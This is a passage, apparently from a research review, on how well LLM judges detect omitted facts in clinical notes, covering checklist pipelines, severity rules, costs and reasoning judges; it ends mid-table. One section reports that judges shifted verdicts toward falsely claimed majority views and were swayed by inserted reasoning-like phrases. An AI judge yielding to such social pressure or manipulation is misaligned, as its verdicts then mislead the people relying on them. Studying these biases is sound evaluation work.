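Considering the opposite makes a judge come up with reasons why a text might be inadequate. If the reason is a missing fact, the judge can find that fact only in its general knowledge or in the source.

In Hills's example of the "too much choice" effect, the model had apparently learned about the failed replications in training but didn't mention them. A judge could catch the same omission in someone else's summary of the research without consulting a source. Asking the judge to consider the opposite probably has the best chance of working in such cases, because the judge has already learned the missing fact and the prompt only has to elicit it.

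Clinical notes are harder. A judge looking for reasons to fail the note about the cough might well consider allergies, since clinical notes normally record them. With the transcript, it can find the penicillin allergy and see that the note omits it. Without the transcript, it can tell only that the note doesn't mention allergies. The same is true of a note about a patient who has none and was never asked, so the judge would have to flag both notes or neither.

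Suppose the patient also said that he'd be abroad for the next six weeks and couldn't come to a follow-up appointment. Nothing about a cough suggests travel plans, so arguing against a PASS won't lead the judge to think of them. The judge can find the omission only by going through the transcript, which an instruction to consider the opposite doesn't tell it to do.

The seller's brochure is an intermediate case. A judge that argues against the brochure can easily suggest that the company left out some failed tests. But that objection could be made to any brochure, and it doesn't show how many were left out. Prompts about how the evidence was selected are a separate remedy.

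All this is inference. None of these studies deleted a fact from a text and then had a judge consider the opposite, and no other published study seems to have measured how this method affects a judge's ability to notice deleted facts or selected evidence.

Besides the clean twins, a fair test would need a condition in which the judge simply gives a second verdict, because any second look might change the result. Hills cites an experiment by the psychologists Herzog and Hertwig that made this comparison with people. Participants answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people just answered twice.

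## Checklists and fact-by-fact checks

Checklist methods replace the open question "is anything missing?" with closed checks, each testing whether the text contains one named fact. They rely on a model to list the facts in the transcript, which it would probably do even for a fact no judge would guess, such as that a patient with a cough is about to spend six weeks abroad. On OmissionBench, such checks separated incomplete notes from complete ones much better than any reworded prompt did for a judge without a reasoning budget, but the most useful version still missed about three-quarters of the incomplete notes.

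### The procedure

Fox and colleagues built the method as a pipeline of separate model calls:

1. Extract. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and writes a numbered list of clinically important facts with the evidence for each. The lists averaged 39 facts.
2. Audit. Another model compares the list with the transcript. It removes duplicates, facts the transcript doesn't support, and facts that no one would expect a note to record, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remained on average.
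3. Check. The judge receives the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
4. Decide. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The extracting model mustn't see the note, because its list could then leave out whatever the note leaves out. To enforce this, a program searches the first two steps' prompts for passages from the note and stops the run if it finds one. The judge doesn't see the severity grades, since knowing that a fact is critical might change how hard it looks for it. It checks all the facts in one call but labels each verdict with the fact's number, so a program can spot any fact the judge skipped and ask about it again.

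For the note about the cough, the result might look like this:

| Fact from the transcript | Severity | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| The cough has lasted three weeks | Supporting | Fully |
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | Critical | Absent |
| The doctor prescribed an inhaler | Critical | Fully |
| The patient will be abroad and can't come to a follow-up | Supporting | Absent |

The program flags this note because of the allergy, and the person who reviews it learns which fact to look for.

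Before the program decides, a model rechecks every fact marked absent. It can overturn the verdict only by quoting the passage that records the fact, and a program confirms that the quotation appears in the note. On the test notes, the model overturned 79 of 299 verdicts, but this barely changed the results for whole notes. Paired discrimination on omissions was 0.752 with the recheck and 0.763 without it.

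Fox and colleagues also ran a basic version that skips the audit and the second look. It asks only whether each fact is present or absent and returns the share that are present. They say their method descends directly from MED-OMIT, a 2023 method that measured omissions in medical summaries by listing facts and weighting them by importance.

### Grading severity

The full version depends on the severity grades, because every note leaves something out. The auditing model works through a written set of questions and stops at the first yes:

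1. Would the next clinician who reads the note plausibly do something different if the fact were missing? If so, it is critical.
2. Would the omission remove a safety net or create a risk for later, as a missing allergy does? If so, it is critical.
3. Would the omission seriously weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one. The travel plans are borderline. They are critical if the next doctor would arrange a telephone review because of them, and supporting if they are only useful background.

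An outside clinician used the same rubric to grade 12 findings from real notes. The clinician's grades matched the existing ones in nine cases and differed by one grade in the other three.

The audit seems stricter than a doctor would be, though. A physician on the team graded ten facts that had triggered flags, without seeing the model's grades, and called only one of them critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician raised five more to critical and rated all ten as at least supporting. A grader who sees a fact on its own can miss why it matters. In one revised case, the fact was that a patient had been coughing a lot for two days. This looked minor until the physician noticed findings in the patient's calf, which together with the cough suggested a blood clot in the lung.

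### Broad criteria and concrete facts

Breaking a judgement into parts helps only if the parts are specific enough. G-Eval splits the task into several broad qualities and asks an open question about each. A checklist judge has a model write about 25 items from each consultation's transcript, then answers them one by one. Fox and colleagues also wrote a deliberately simple method in the style of RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library. Their method extracts about 62 facts from the transcript and computes a coverage score, the share of those facts in the note.

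| Method | What the judge checks | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | Broad qualities, one open question each | 0.568 | 0.890 |
| Best baseline judge | The whole note, eight times | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Checklist judge | About 25 items | 0.647 | 0.744 |
| Coverage score | About 62 facts | 0.817 | 0.665 |

G-Eval did worse than the best baseline judge on omissions, so splitting the judgement wasn't enough. The checklist judge did only slightly better than that baseline, and the coverage score did far better than both.

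A check can catch an omission only if the missing fact is on the list and the judge marks it absent, so the detection rate can't be higher than the share of omitted facts that the list contains. This may explain the checklist judge's weak result. The clean notes in OmissionBench contain an average of 25 to 33 core facts, depending on where the consultation came from, so a list of 25 items will probably leave some out.

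Making the list even longer doesn't seem to help. On a set of notes that no prompt search had used, the 62-fact recipe scored 0.801 on omissions, while the basic pipeline, with about 39 facts, scored between 0.771 and 0.801 over three runs. The longer list also included many details that a good note would leave out. The recipe's natural rule is to flag any note that doesn't fully cover the list, and this flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. A better threshold on the same scores caught 20.9% of the incomplete notes with 10.0% false alarms.

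### Checklists written without a source

A judge of a chatbot's medical advice has no transcript to draw a checklist from. DeLucia and colleagues tried checklists on the MedExpert questions about prenatal care and mental health. For each question, a model wrote the criteria for a complete answer, using the two most similar HealthBench questions and their criteria as examples. The judge then marked each criterion met or not met, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least three-quarters of the criteria.

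None of the three judges did better than chance. The false-alarm rates in this table follow from the published recall and precision.

| Judge on MedExpert | Detection | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 57% | 57% | 0.50 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 59% | 62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 Mini's checklists made it call practically every answer incomplete. The other two flagged complete and incomplete answers about equally often.

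Although the checks were closed, the items were guesses. For the pregnant woman who asked about lifting weights, a model would probably list general warning signs and could easily leave out the clinician's concern, that a weight might fall on her abdomen. An answer could then meet every item and still omit that concern.

Besides lacking a source, MedExpert differs from OmissionBench in how its omissions were labeled. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact that the transcript contained, while the MedExpert labels rest on clinicians' opinions about what an answer should have included. Even a perfect list might disagree with some of those opinions.

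On HealthBench, checklist judges had AUCs of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.93, but the test was not independent. The correct labels came from GPT-4.1 checking each answer against HealthBench's criteria, and the checklist judges then checked the same answers against the same criteria. The high AUCs therefore show that other models mostly agree with GPT-4.1 about which items an answer meets, so DeLucia and colleagues excluded these scores from their comparison.

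The result does show that models tend to reach similar verdicts when they check against the same list. But they could share GPT-4.1's mistakes. In the original HealthBench study, GPT-4.1's F1 against clinicians' own judgements was 0.79.

### Separating the list from the checks

Unlike a plain judge, the pipeline has a list of facts and returns a verdict on each one. To see which difference matters more, Fox and colleagues added the audited list to a plain judge's prompt but still asked for a single score from 0 to 10. They compared the methods on 131 omissions from 47 consultations that they had kept out of every prompt search.

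| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|
| Plain judge, one score | 0.570 |
| Plain judge with the list in its prompt, one score | 0.634 |
| Basic pipeline, a closed check on each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounts for 0.064 of the 0.216 difference between the plain judge and the pipeline, or about 30%. The closed checks account for the rest. None of these judges had a reasoning budget, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

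The figure for the judge with the list comes from one run, and three runs of the plain judge ranged from 0.508 to 0.603, so the gain from the list alone could be partly noise. The two lists also differed slightly, because the basic pipeline used the unaudited one. The gain from the closed checks is much larger than either problem is likely to explain.

Even when given the list, the judge used only four different scores across 198 notes, so many incomplete notes tied with their complete versions. A judge that must mark the allergy as present or absent has to decide on that fact separately, instead of scoring the whole note an 8 on a general impression.

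The basic pipeline was also more consistent. Its three runs differed by 0.03, compared with 0.12 for three runs of the best baseline judge on the same pairs. The pipeline ordered more pairs correctly than the baseline in 25 of the 47 consultations and fewer in seven, so the improvement didn't come from just a few easy consultations.

### Checklists outside medicine

Research on other subjects also favours specific criteria, but the gains are less clear. DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2025 study of BigGenBench, a general benchmark of written answers, in which criteria written for each question matched human judgement better than coarse criteria did. Chen and colleagues' word-list experiment is closer to the problem of omissions. In it, models did better at judging words one at a time than at listing them.

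In their experiments on science and medical questions, Zhang and colleagues also compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. True-or-false verdicts were more accurate in all four settings when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but ratings were more accurate in three of the four with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The true-or-false judges usually caught more of the unmet criteria, although this may depend partly on where Zhang and colleagues set the passing score on the 0-to-10 scale. But when they used the judges' verdicts to train other models, the 0-to-10 ratings gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. The ratings produced fewer ties between answers, which gave the models more to learn from.

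None of these studies tested whether a checklist judge would notice a fact removed from a finished text. The evidence that closed checks help with omissions therefore comes mainly from OmissionBench, a clinical benchmark from August 2026.

### Why an average hides a missing fact

A judge that returns 38 verdicts still has to decide whether to flag the note. The usual method is an average. Zhang and colleagues give the general formula for a text judged against *K* criteria, where criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ and *z*ₖ is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if not:

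score = Σ *w*ₖ*z*ₖ / Σ max(*w*ₖ, 0).

With *K* equally weighted criteria, one unmet criterion lowers the score by 1/*K*. That is 10 points out of 100 with ten criteria, but only 2.6 with 38. A longer list is more likely to include the missing fact, but that fact counts for less in the average.

Suppose a transcript yields 38 facts, of which 10 are critical, 20 supporting and 8 peripheral. One note leaves out only the penicillin allergy, while another leaves out two supporting details, as concise notes often do.

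| Invented example | Allergy missing | Two supporting details missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 37/38 = 97.4% | 36/38 = 94.7% |
| Weighted average (critical 4, supporting 2, peripheral 1) | 84/88 = 95.5% | 84/88 = 95.5% |
| Flag if any critical fact is absent | Flag | Pass |

The plain average ranks the dangerous note above the harmless one. The example's weighted score uses the weights that Fox and colleagues used for the full version, but these only give the two notes the same score. Heavier weights would separate them, but several small gaps could still count as much as one serious gap.

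Something similar happened on the test notes. The average score was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for incomplete ones, so any threshold had to fall within a very narrow range. (The complete notes fell short of 1 partly because they contain every core fact on the benchmark's own list, and the pipeline's list sometimes includes others.)

Thresholding the average at a 2.1% false-alarm rate caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6% (27 of 131). Both methods use the same verdicts, so the improvement required no further calls to the model.

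The basic version can't use this rule because it has no severity grades. It ranks pairs slightly better, with a paired discrimination of 0.786 against the full version's 0.762, but it is less useful for deciding which notes to check.

### Results on the full benchmark

Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing the verdicts on these 131 omissions, which could have made it look better than it is. On the full evaluation set, it caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes (72 of 293) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones (3 of 112). It caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions that played no part in choosing the rule, so there is no sign that it works only on the notes that suggested it.

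The basic version's early result held up less well. It caught 31.2% of the incomplete notes with 9.4% false alarms in a small development trial, but 16.0% with 8.5% false alarms on the larger held-out set.

The rule found 39.7% of the omissions that the benchmark graded as critical. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection of all omissions to 59.0%, but it then also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes routinely leave out supporting details.

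If 30% of a clinic's notes were incomplete, about 80% of the notes flagged by the critical-fact rule would be incomplete. That share would fall to 58% if the true false-alarm rate were 7.6%, the top of the confidence interval. A pass is much weaker evidence, since about 25% of the notes that passed would still be incomplete, compared with 30% before the check.

Human reviewers miss many omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which clinicians with the source document in front of them found 50.4% of the omissions, though that study used different texts.

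The rule also worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, catching 22.1% of the held-out incomplete notes at the same 2.1% false-alarm rate. But a plain Gemini judge caught 16.5% at that rate, so the pipeline's advantage may be smaller with models that are better at noticing omissions on their own. The next section covers another alternative, a single prompt that makes a reasoning model list the facts itself.

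### A physician's verdicts

The full pipeline and the best baseline judge gave opposite verdicts on 35 notes. A physician on the team reviewed ten of these, without knowing which judge had given which verdict or whether anyone had edited the note, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

In six of the ten, the pipeline named the fact that the benchmark had removed, while the baseline judge passed the note. These facts included an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain on pressing the abdomen that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. In three others, the baseline judge flagged the note and the pipeline didn't. The physician confirmed that the fact in question was present, but two of those notes contained a different planted error, which the baseline judge might have noticed instead. Without those two notes, the score was eight to nil.

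The tenth was a supposedly complete note that the pipeline had flagged for omitting the patient's age, 74. The physician agreed that the age was missing but graded it as supporting, so Fox and colleagues still count the flag as a false alarm.

The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the physician is an author on the study and designed the tests. The sample also came only from notes on which the two judges disagreed, so it can't show how often both missed the same omission.

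### Does the benchmark favour the method?

Fox and colleagues made the incomplete notes by listing the facts in a transcript and removing one. The pipeline also lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for the missing one, and the same model wrote the lists in both cases. The pipeline could be doing well because it repeats the steps that created the test.

Their strongest reply is that the RAGAS-style recipe, which uses different prompts and has the judge model extract the facts, did as well as the basic pipeline on the same pairs. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's tendencies or the wording of one prompt. They also point out that their extraction method recovered nearly all the facts that people had written down for the same consultations, and that DeLucia and colleagues independently found plain judges weak at this kind of task.

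These replies don't fully answer the objection. The recipe also works by listing facts from the transcript, and DeLucia and colleagues' results don't support this approach, since their checklists failed. Every omission in OmissionBench is a fact that a model can find in the transcript. Clinicians might care about other gaps, such as a question that the doctor should have asked and didn't, and no list drawn from the transcript would include those. No outside clinician has confirmed that the benchmark's omissions are the ones that matter in practice. The tests on commercial notes, described below, are less circular because their omissions occurred naturally.

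### Costs

The full pipeline costs about 45 cents a note, at prices from August 2026. The audit accounts for 71% of this and the extraction for 19%. Both run once per consultation, so the cost per note falls when several notes come from the same one. For *m* notes it is roughly

$0.406 / *m* + $0.044.

The table compares four methods on the full evaluation set, again assuming that 30% of the notes are incomplete.

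| Method | Detection | False alarms | Flagged notes that are incomplete | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written omission judge, any critical omission listed | 9.6% | 0.9% | 82% | $0.005 |
| Best baseline judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 35% | $0.036 |
| Coverage score over 62 facts | 20.9% | 10.0% | 47% | At least $0.030 |
| Full pipeline, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 80% | $0.45 |

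For 1,000 notes, 300 of them incomplete, the hand-written judge would find about 29 of the incomplete ones for $5, and the pipeline would find about 74 for $450. Each of the extra 45 would cost about $10, which may be cheap for catching a missed allergy but expensive for most other uses of a model judge. Fox and colleagues suggest grading severity during extraction or using a cheaper model to extract the facts, but they haven't tested either. Dropping the second look would save about 1.4 cents a note.

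### Errors that the checks miss

Fact-by-fact checks are poor at catching false statements. On the full evaluation set, the pipeline's average score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on commissions, against 0.939 for the best baseline judge. An invented examination finding doesn't remove any fact from the note, so coverage stays the same. In ten pairs where one note contained an invented statement, the pipeline tended to score that note higher than the matching clean note, with a paired discrimination of 0.300. Ten pairs are too few to show how large the problem is, but a coverage score can easily reward a note for containing more.

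As with the hand-written omission judge, a developer needs a separate judge for accuracy. Some checklists cover both omissions and accuracy by adding criteria that describe faults and giving them negative weights, but this catches only faults that someone thought of in advance.

Omissions are also hard to detect when the note mentions the fact somewhere else. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section while the assessment still refers to it. The critical-fact rule caught the omission in none of the 57 notes of this kind. On the held-out notes, it caught 33.9% of the omissions when the fact was gone entirely, 16.7% when a fragment remained, and none when the note still restated it in full.

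Whether these are failures is debatable. The prompt for the basic version tells the judge that a fact in an unexpected section counts as recorded, so a verdict of "present" follows the instructions. A doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact, which appears in the assessment or plan in 37 of the 61 such pairs that Fox and colleagues built. But in 55 of the 61 it is under the wrong heading, so a doctor who looks only at the examination section would miss it.

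They suggest checking each section against the facts that belong in it. In the allergy example, the question would change from "does the note record the penicillin allergy anywhere?" to "does the allergy section record it?" They haven't tried this, and it might produce more false alarms on notes that are merely organised differently.

### Real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran the full pipeline on the 261 commercial notes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission, and the panel of models had found no errors in the other 174.

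| Judge on commercial notes | Detection | False alarms | Flagged notes with a verified omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline judge | 29.9% | 9.8% | 60% |
| Full pipeline, any critical fact absent | 51.7% | 22.4% | 54% |

The pipeline detected incomplete notes at twice the baseline judge's rate, but its false-alarm rate was more than eight times as high. A slightly smaller share of its flags were correct.

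The main reason is probably that real notes leave out more. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note, as it had on the benchmark, but marked 2.0 of them absent instead of 1.1. Some of the "false" alarms may also be real omissions that the panel missed or considered too minor. In a related experiment, the share of the commercial notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the reviewing instructions were. The 22.4% is therefore an upper limit on the pipeline's errors.

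When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it usually found the right one. It flagged 45 of the 87 such notes, and in 34 of those 45, one of the facts it named matched the one that the panel had found. A program matched the facts by comparing words, and a stricter setting would reduce the 34 to 26. This is still the best evidence that the method works on omissions that nobody planted, though models verified them.

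A false-alarm rate measured on repaired notes may not hold for the notes a product writes. The obvious adjustment is to narrow the definition of "critical", using grades from clinicians who have seen the product's own notes. Fox and colleagues haven't done this yet, so no setting of the pipeline has been shown to keep false alarms below 10% on real notes.

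## Reasoning models as judges

The fact-by-fact pipeline uses separate calls to list the facts in a transcript and to look for each one in the note. A model that reasons before it answers could do both jobs in one call. It might list the cough, the allergy, the inhaler and the travel plans, look for each in the note, and then give a score.

This reasoning works much like a critique written before the verdict, but it is usually longer, and the model can correct itself along the way.

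### Three different changes

"Using a reasoning model as the judge" can mean any of three things:

- **A different model.** The developer replaces a model that answers directly with one trained to work through problems at length. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same family but answers directly.
- **A larger reasoning budget.** The developer keeps the model and the prompt but lets the model deliberate for longer, usually by changing a setting.
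- **A judge trained by reinforcement learning.** The developer runs a model on examples with known verdicts and rewards it when its reasoning ends in the right one. JudgeLRM is a family of judges made this way.

Only the second change isolates the effect of deliberation. A different model may also know more or follow instructions better. Reinforcement learning can change what the judge looks for, so the result depends on the training examples. If few of those examples require noticing a missing fact, the judge gets little practice at it, however long it reasons.

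### Accuracy and consistency

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the second change. They used three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each of which can run with its thinking mode on or off. Each model picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, and saw each pair in both orders.

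Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every size. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The gains were largest where the judge had the most room to improve. On the hard chat questions, thinking changed 22.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as answering directly. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 8.2 times as much and raised average accuracy by only 4.5 points.

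Safety was an exception. A written rubric without thinking scored 95.3% there, compared with 87.7% for thinking without a rubric. Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety judgements follow a policy, which a rubric can spell out. Finding omissions may be similar, since a list of facts to check helped so much on OmissionBench.

They also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts. They swapped the order of the responses, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed a response to a well-known system or to a person from a particular group, added an irrelevant sentence, or padded the worse response. On average across the six tests, the verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. Consistency was lowest with padding, at 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without.

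A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that overlooks the missing allergy every time would still score well on consistency.

### Reasoning models under pressure

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) studied the first change by comparing reasoning models with related models that answer directly. It paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3-70B. R1-70b is a version of that Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The study also included GPT-4o for comparison.

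In one experiment, the judges read a false claim that most people preferred the worse of two responses, then chose between the responses. The table averages the published accuracies over four sets of human preferences.

| Judge | Reasoning model? | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 71% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | No | 74% | 37% |
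| R1-70b | Yes | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | No | 73% | 66% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this pressure, but on average each reasoning model in their study lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning relative. Reasoning was still far from a complete defence, and GPT-4o, which answers directly, held up best. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often began with an independent assessment and then gradually changed its criteria until they fitted the majority's supposed view.

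The reasoning models did better on multiple-choice questions with factual answers. When a wrong answer in mathematics came with a false claim that experts supported it, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 60% to 33%. The advantage didn't extend to history, where these two models lost 17 and 18 points, and R1-70b lost 32, nearly twice as much as the Llama model it came from.

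Wang and colleagues also found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made the judges more likely to choose the second. They attribute this to training that favours text resembling reasoning. Asking a judge to reflect on its own reasoning reduced the biases they studied by up to 16% on factual questions and 10% on preferences, and worked particularly well for reasoning models.

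Judges in both studies had to ignore something misleading in the text, such as a false claim about popularity. Neither study deleted a fact to see whether the judge would notice. The models are also old by current standards, and the Qwen3 models were very small even for 2025.

### Identical prompts with a larger budget

OmissionBench tests this directly. Most of its judges, including all eight baselines, ran with no reasoning and a 1,024-token limit on the answer, because Fox and colleagues wanted to match the resources evaluations typically use. They then re-ran several prompts verbatim with high reasoning effort and a 12,000-token limit. The judge was GPT-5.4 throughout, and the test used the 131 omissions from consultations that had not been part of any prompt search.

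| Prompt | Paired discrimination, no reasoning | Paired discrimination, high reasoning | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Plain judge with a list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Hand-written omission judge | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Prompt from the automated search | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

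The reasoning budget clearly helped the plain judge and the searched prompt. At a medium setting, the plain judge scored 0.641, between its other two scores, as expected if reasoning caused the gain. The hand-written judge gained almost nothing, but its high-reasoning score comes from one run, and the interval allows a gain of up to 0.07.

The three prompts that didn't include a list of facts scored from 0.546 to 0.635 without reasoning and from 0.649 to 0.670 with it. The exact wording of the prompt seems to matter less when the judge can reason, at least for ranking a note against its clean version.

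Closed checks still did better than deliberation. The basic pipeline, which asks whether each listed fact is present, scored 0.786 on the same pairs without any reasoning, so the larger budget closed about half the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline. A judge that had both the list and the larger budget but gave one overall score reached only 0.699, and it cost about three times as much per note as the pipeline's checking step.

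Reasoning also seems to add little once the questions are closed. In an early test with 32 omissions, the pipeline's paired discrimination was 0.828 when the checker answered directly and 0.813 when it reasoned at medium effort. The check cost nearly five times as much with reasoning. The test had too few omissions for the small drop to be meaningful, but it showed no sign of a benefit.

The checker in the full pipeline needed some reasoning because it had to choose among three labels. Without reasoning, in a trial on four notes, it marked 147 facts as fully recorded and three as absent, and never used "partly recorded". It began to use that label when Fox and colleagues allowed medium reasoning effort.

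### The gap between omissions and commissions

The judges also got better at detecting commissions when they reasoned. On the smaller test set, they improved with every prompt that got a larger budget, and Fox and colleagues say the gap between the two kinds of error widened. That set contains only 20 commissions, too few to measure the size of the change, though they can show its direction.

Results on the full benchmark, with 202 commissions, are available for the searched prompt:

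| Searched prompt | Omissions | Commissions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.549 | 0.861 | 0.312 |
| High reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 0.308 |

Here the gap between commissions and omissions hardly changed. The judge now correctly orders nearly every pair with a commission, but it still does little better than chance on many omissions. Reasoning made no difference when the note restated the removed fact in full elsewhere. For those omissions, paired discrimination stayed between 0.495 and 0.546 with the four prompts.

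### A prompt that needed room to work

The searched prompt came from the first of Fox and colleagues' automated searches, which had seemed to fail. None of the human-written prompts that the search started from told the judge to list the transcript's facts. The model that rewrote the prompts added this step, and the search accepted that version in the fourth of its 40 rounds.

The resulting prompt is about 9,000 characters long and gives the judge this procedure:

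1. Build a "mental inventory" of the clinically important facts in the transcript, then check whether the note carries each one.
2. Check every clinically meaningful statement in the note against the transcript.
3. Decide how much each problem matters. One critical omission or alteration is enough to fail the note, while peripheral details don't count.
4. Return a score from 0 to 10, followed by a list of problems.

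It also warns the judge about vague mentions that hide an omission. For example, a note may record that the doctor ordered blood tests but leave out the suspected condition that makes the results useful. Another passage lists things the judge shouldn't penalise, including paraphrase, standard abbreviations and brevity.

The prompt allows no text before the final answer, which begins with the score. A model with no reasoning budget, like the judge in the search, therefore can't write the inventory before it gives a score.

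Fox and colleagues haven't run a search in which the judge can reason. Such a search might keep different prompts, so the success of their existing search doesn't show how much automated searching could achieve.

### A threshold at the top of the scale

With high reasoning effort, the searched prompt gave a perfect 10 to 45, 46 and 45 of the 47 complete notes in the smaller test set over three runs. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This rule caught 32.1% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged one of the 47 complete ones (2.1%). Without a reasoning budget, the best threshold for the same prompt caught 10.3% of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

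They had chosen the rule after seeing the scores from the first run but kept it unchanged for the full evaluation set, where it caught 108 of the 293 incomplete notes (36.9%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 112 complete ones (6.2%). Among the benchmark's GPT-family judges with false alarm rates below 10%, this was the highest detection rate.

| Omissions in the full evaluation set | Share caught |
|---|---|
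| All omissions | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions | 58.9% |
| Fact gone entirely | 53.3% |
| Part of the fact remains | 27.9% |
| Fact restated in full elsewhere | 7.0% |

The last figure is close to the false-alarm rate, so the judge was hardly detecting those omissions at all.

If 30% of 1,000 notes were incomplete, this judge would find about 111 of the 300 and wrongly flag about 44 complete notes, so about 72% of its flags would be correct. The full pipeline would find about 74 and wrongly flag 19. About 22% of the notes the reasoning judge passed would be incomplete.

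To check whether the higher detection rate was due to chance, Fox and colleagues compared the two methods consultation by consultation. The reasoning judge alone flagged incomplete notes from 25 consultations, and the pipeline alone flagged them from seven (p = 0.002). Each method caught some omissions the other missed, so using both might find more but would also raise more false alarms.

The reasoning judge is also cheaper, at about 4.6 cents per call compared with 45 cents per note for the full pipeline. But the 36.9% comes from a majority of three runs, which would cost up to about 14 cents. A single run caught between 38.6% and 41.0%, with false alarms between 6.2% and 9.8%.

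Taking the majority removed few of the false alarms. If each run wrongly flagged a random 8% of complete notes, the chance that at least two of three would flag the same one would be

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ = 0.018,

or about 2%. The observed rate was 6.2%, so the runs must mostly have flagged the same notes. Some of those notes may really be missing something, because Fox and colleagues checked them against a list of facts, which doesn't include everything in the transcript.

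The rule depends on complete notes scoring a perfect 10. Most of the incomplete notes it caught scored exactly 9, so the judge separates the two kinds of note largely by a single point. Flagging only notes that score below 9 cuts detection to 14.3% and false alarms to 0.9%. If another set of complete notes scored 9 instead of 10, the original rule would flag all of them.

The prompt encourages perfect scores by telling the judge to give full credit to a faithful and complete note. Even so, the share of clean notes that scored 10 fell from 96–98% in the smaller test set to 90–94% in the full one, which is why the false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 6.2%.

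It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the searched prompt, because the plain judge with the same budget ranked pairs just as well (0.670 against 0.669). Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain judge would also give complete notes a 10. If it did, a developer could use the same rule with a much shorter prompt.

The searched prompt has the judge list what is missing, but Fox and colleagues treat its flag as only a score, in contrast to the pipeline's flag, which identifies the fact a clinician should check. A developer could also show the judge's list to the clinician, after testing how often it identifies the right fact.

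### A second model family

Fox and colleagues also ran the searched prompt on Gemini 3.1 Pro, again at high reasoning effort. Over several runs, the model gave 43 to 45 of the 47 clean notes a 10. The same rule caught 34.4% of the incomplete notes and falsely flagged 6.4% of the clean ones, which is only three notes. Paired discrimination was 0.659 on omissions and 0.975 on commissions, nearly the same as GPT-5.4's, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

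Gemini may not need such an elaborate prompt. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, with a plain prompt requesting a score on support and completeness, it gave many complete notes a 10. Flagging every note that scored below 10 caught 44.9% of the incomplete notes on the full evaluation set, with 9.6% false alarms. With the same prompt and no reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 4.7%, with 5.7% false alarms.

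As in the earlier Gemini tests, the difference could come from the model or from its reasoning. The two Gemini results also come from different sets of notes, so they don't show which prompt is better. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have successors, and developers using those should test a plain prompt with a reasoning budget before adopting a long prompt.

### Commercial notes

The rule failed when Fox and colleagues applied it to the 261 commercial notes. It flagged 74 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, but also 77 of the 174 in which the panel of models found no errors. Only 97 of those 174 notes scored 10, and 54 scored 9.

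They then used the same scores to look for a better threshold. The table compares the results with those of the two other judges they ran on these notes.

| Judge on commercial notes | Detection | False alarms | Flagged notes with a verified omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched prompt, score below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% | 49% |
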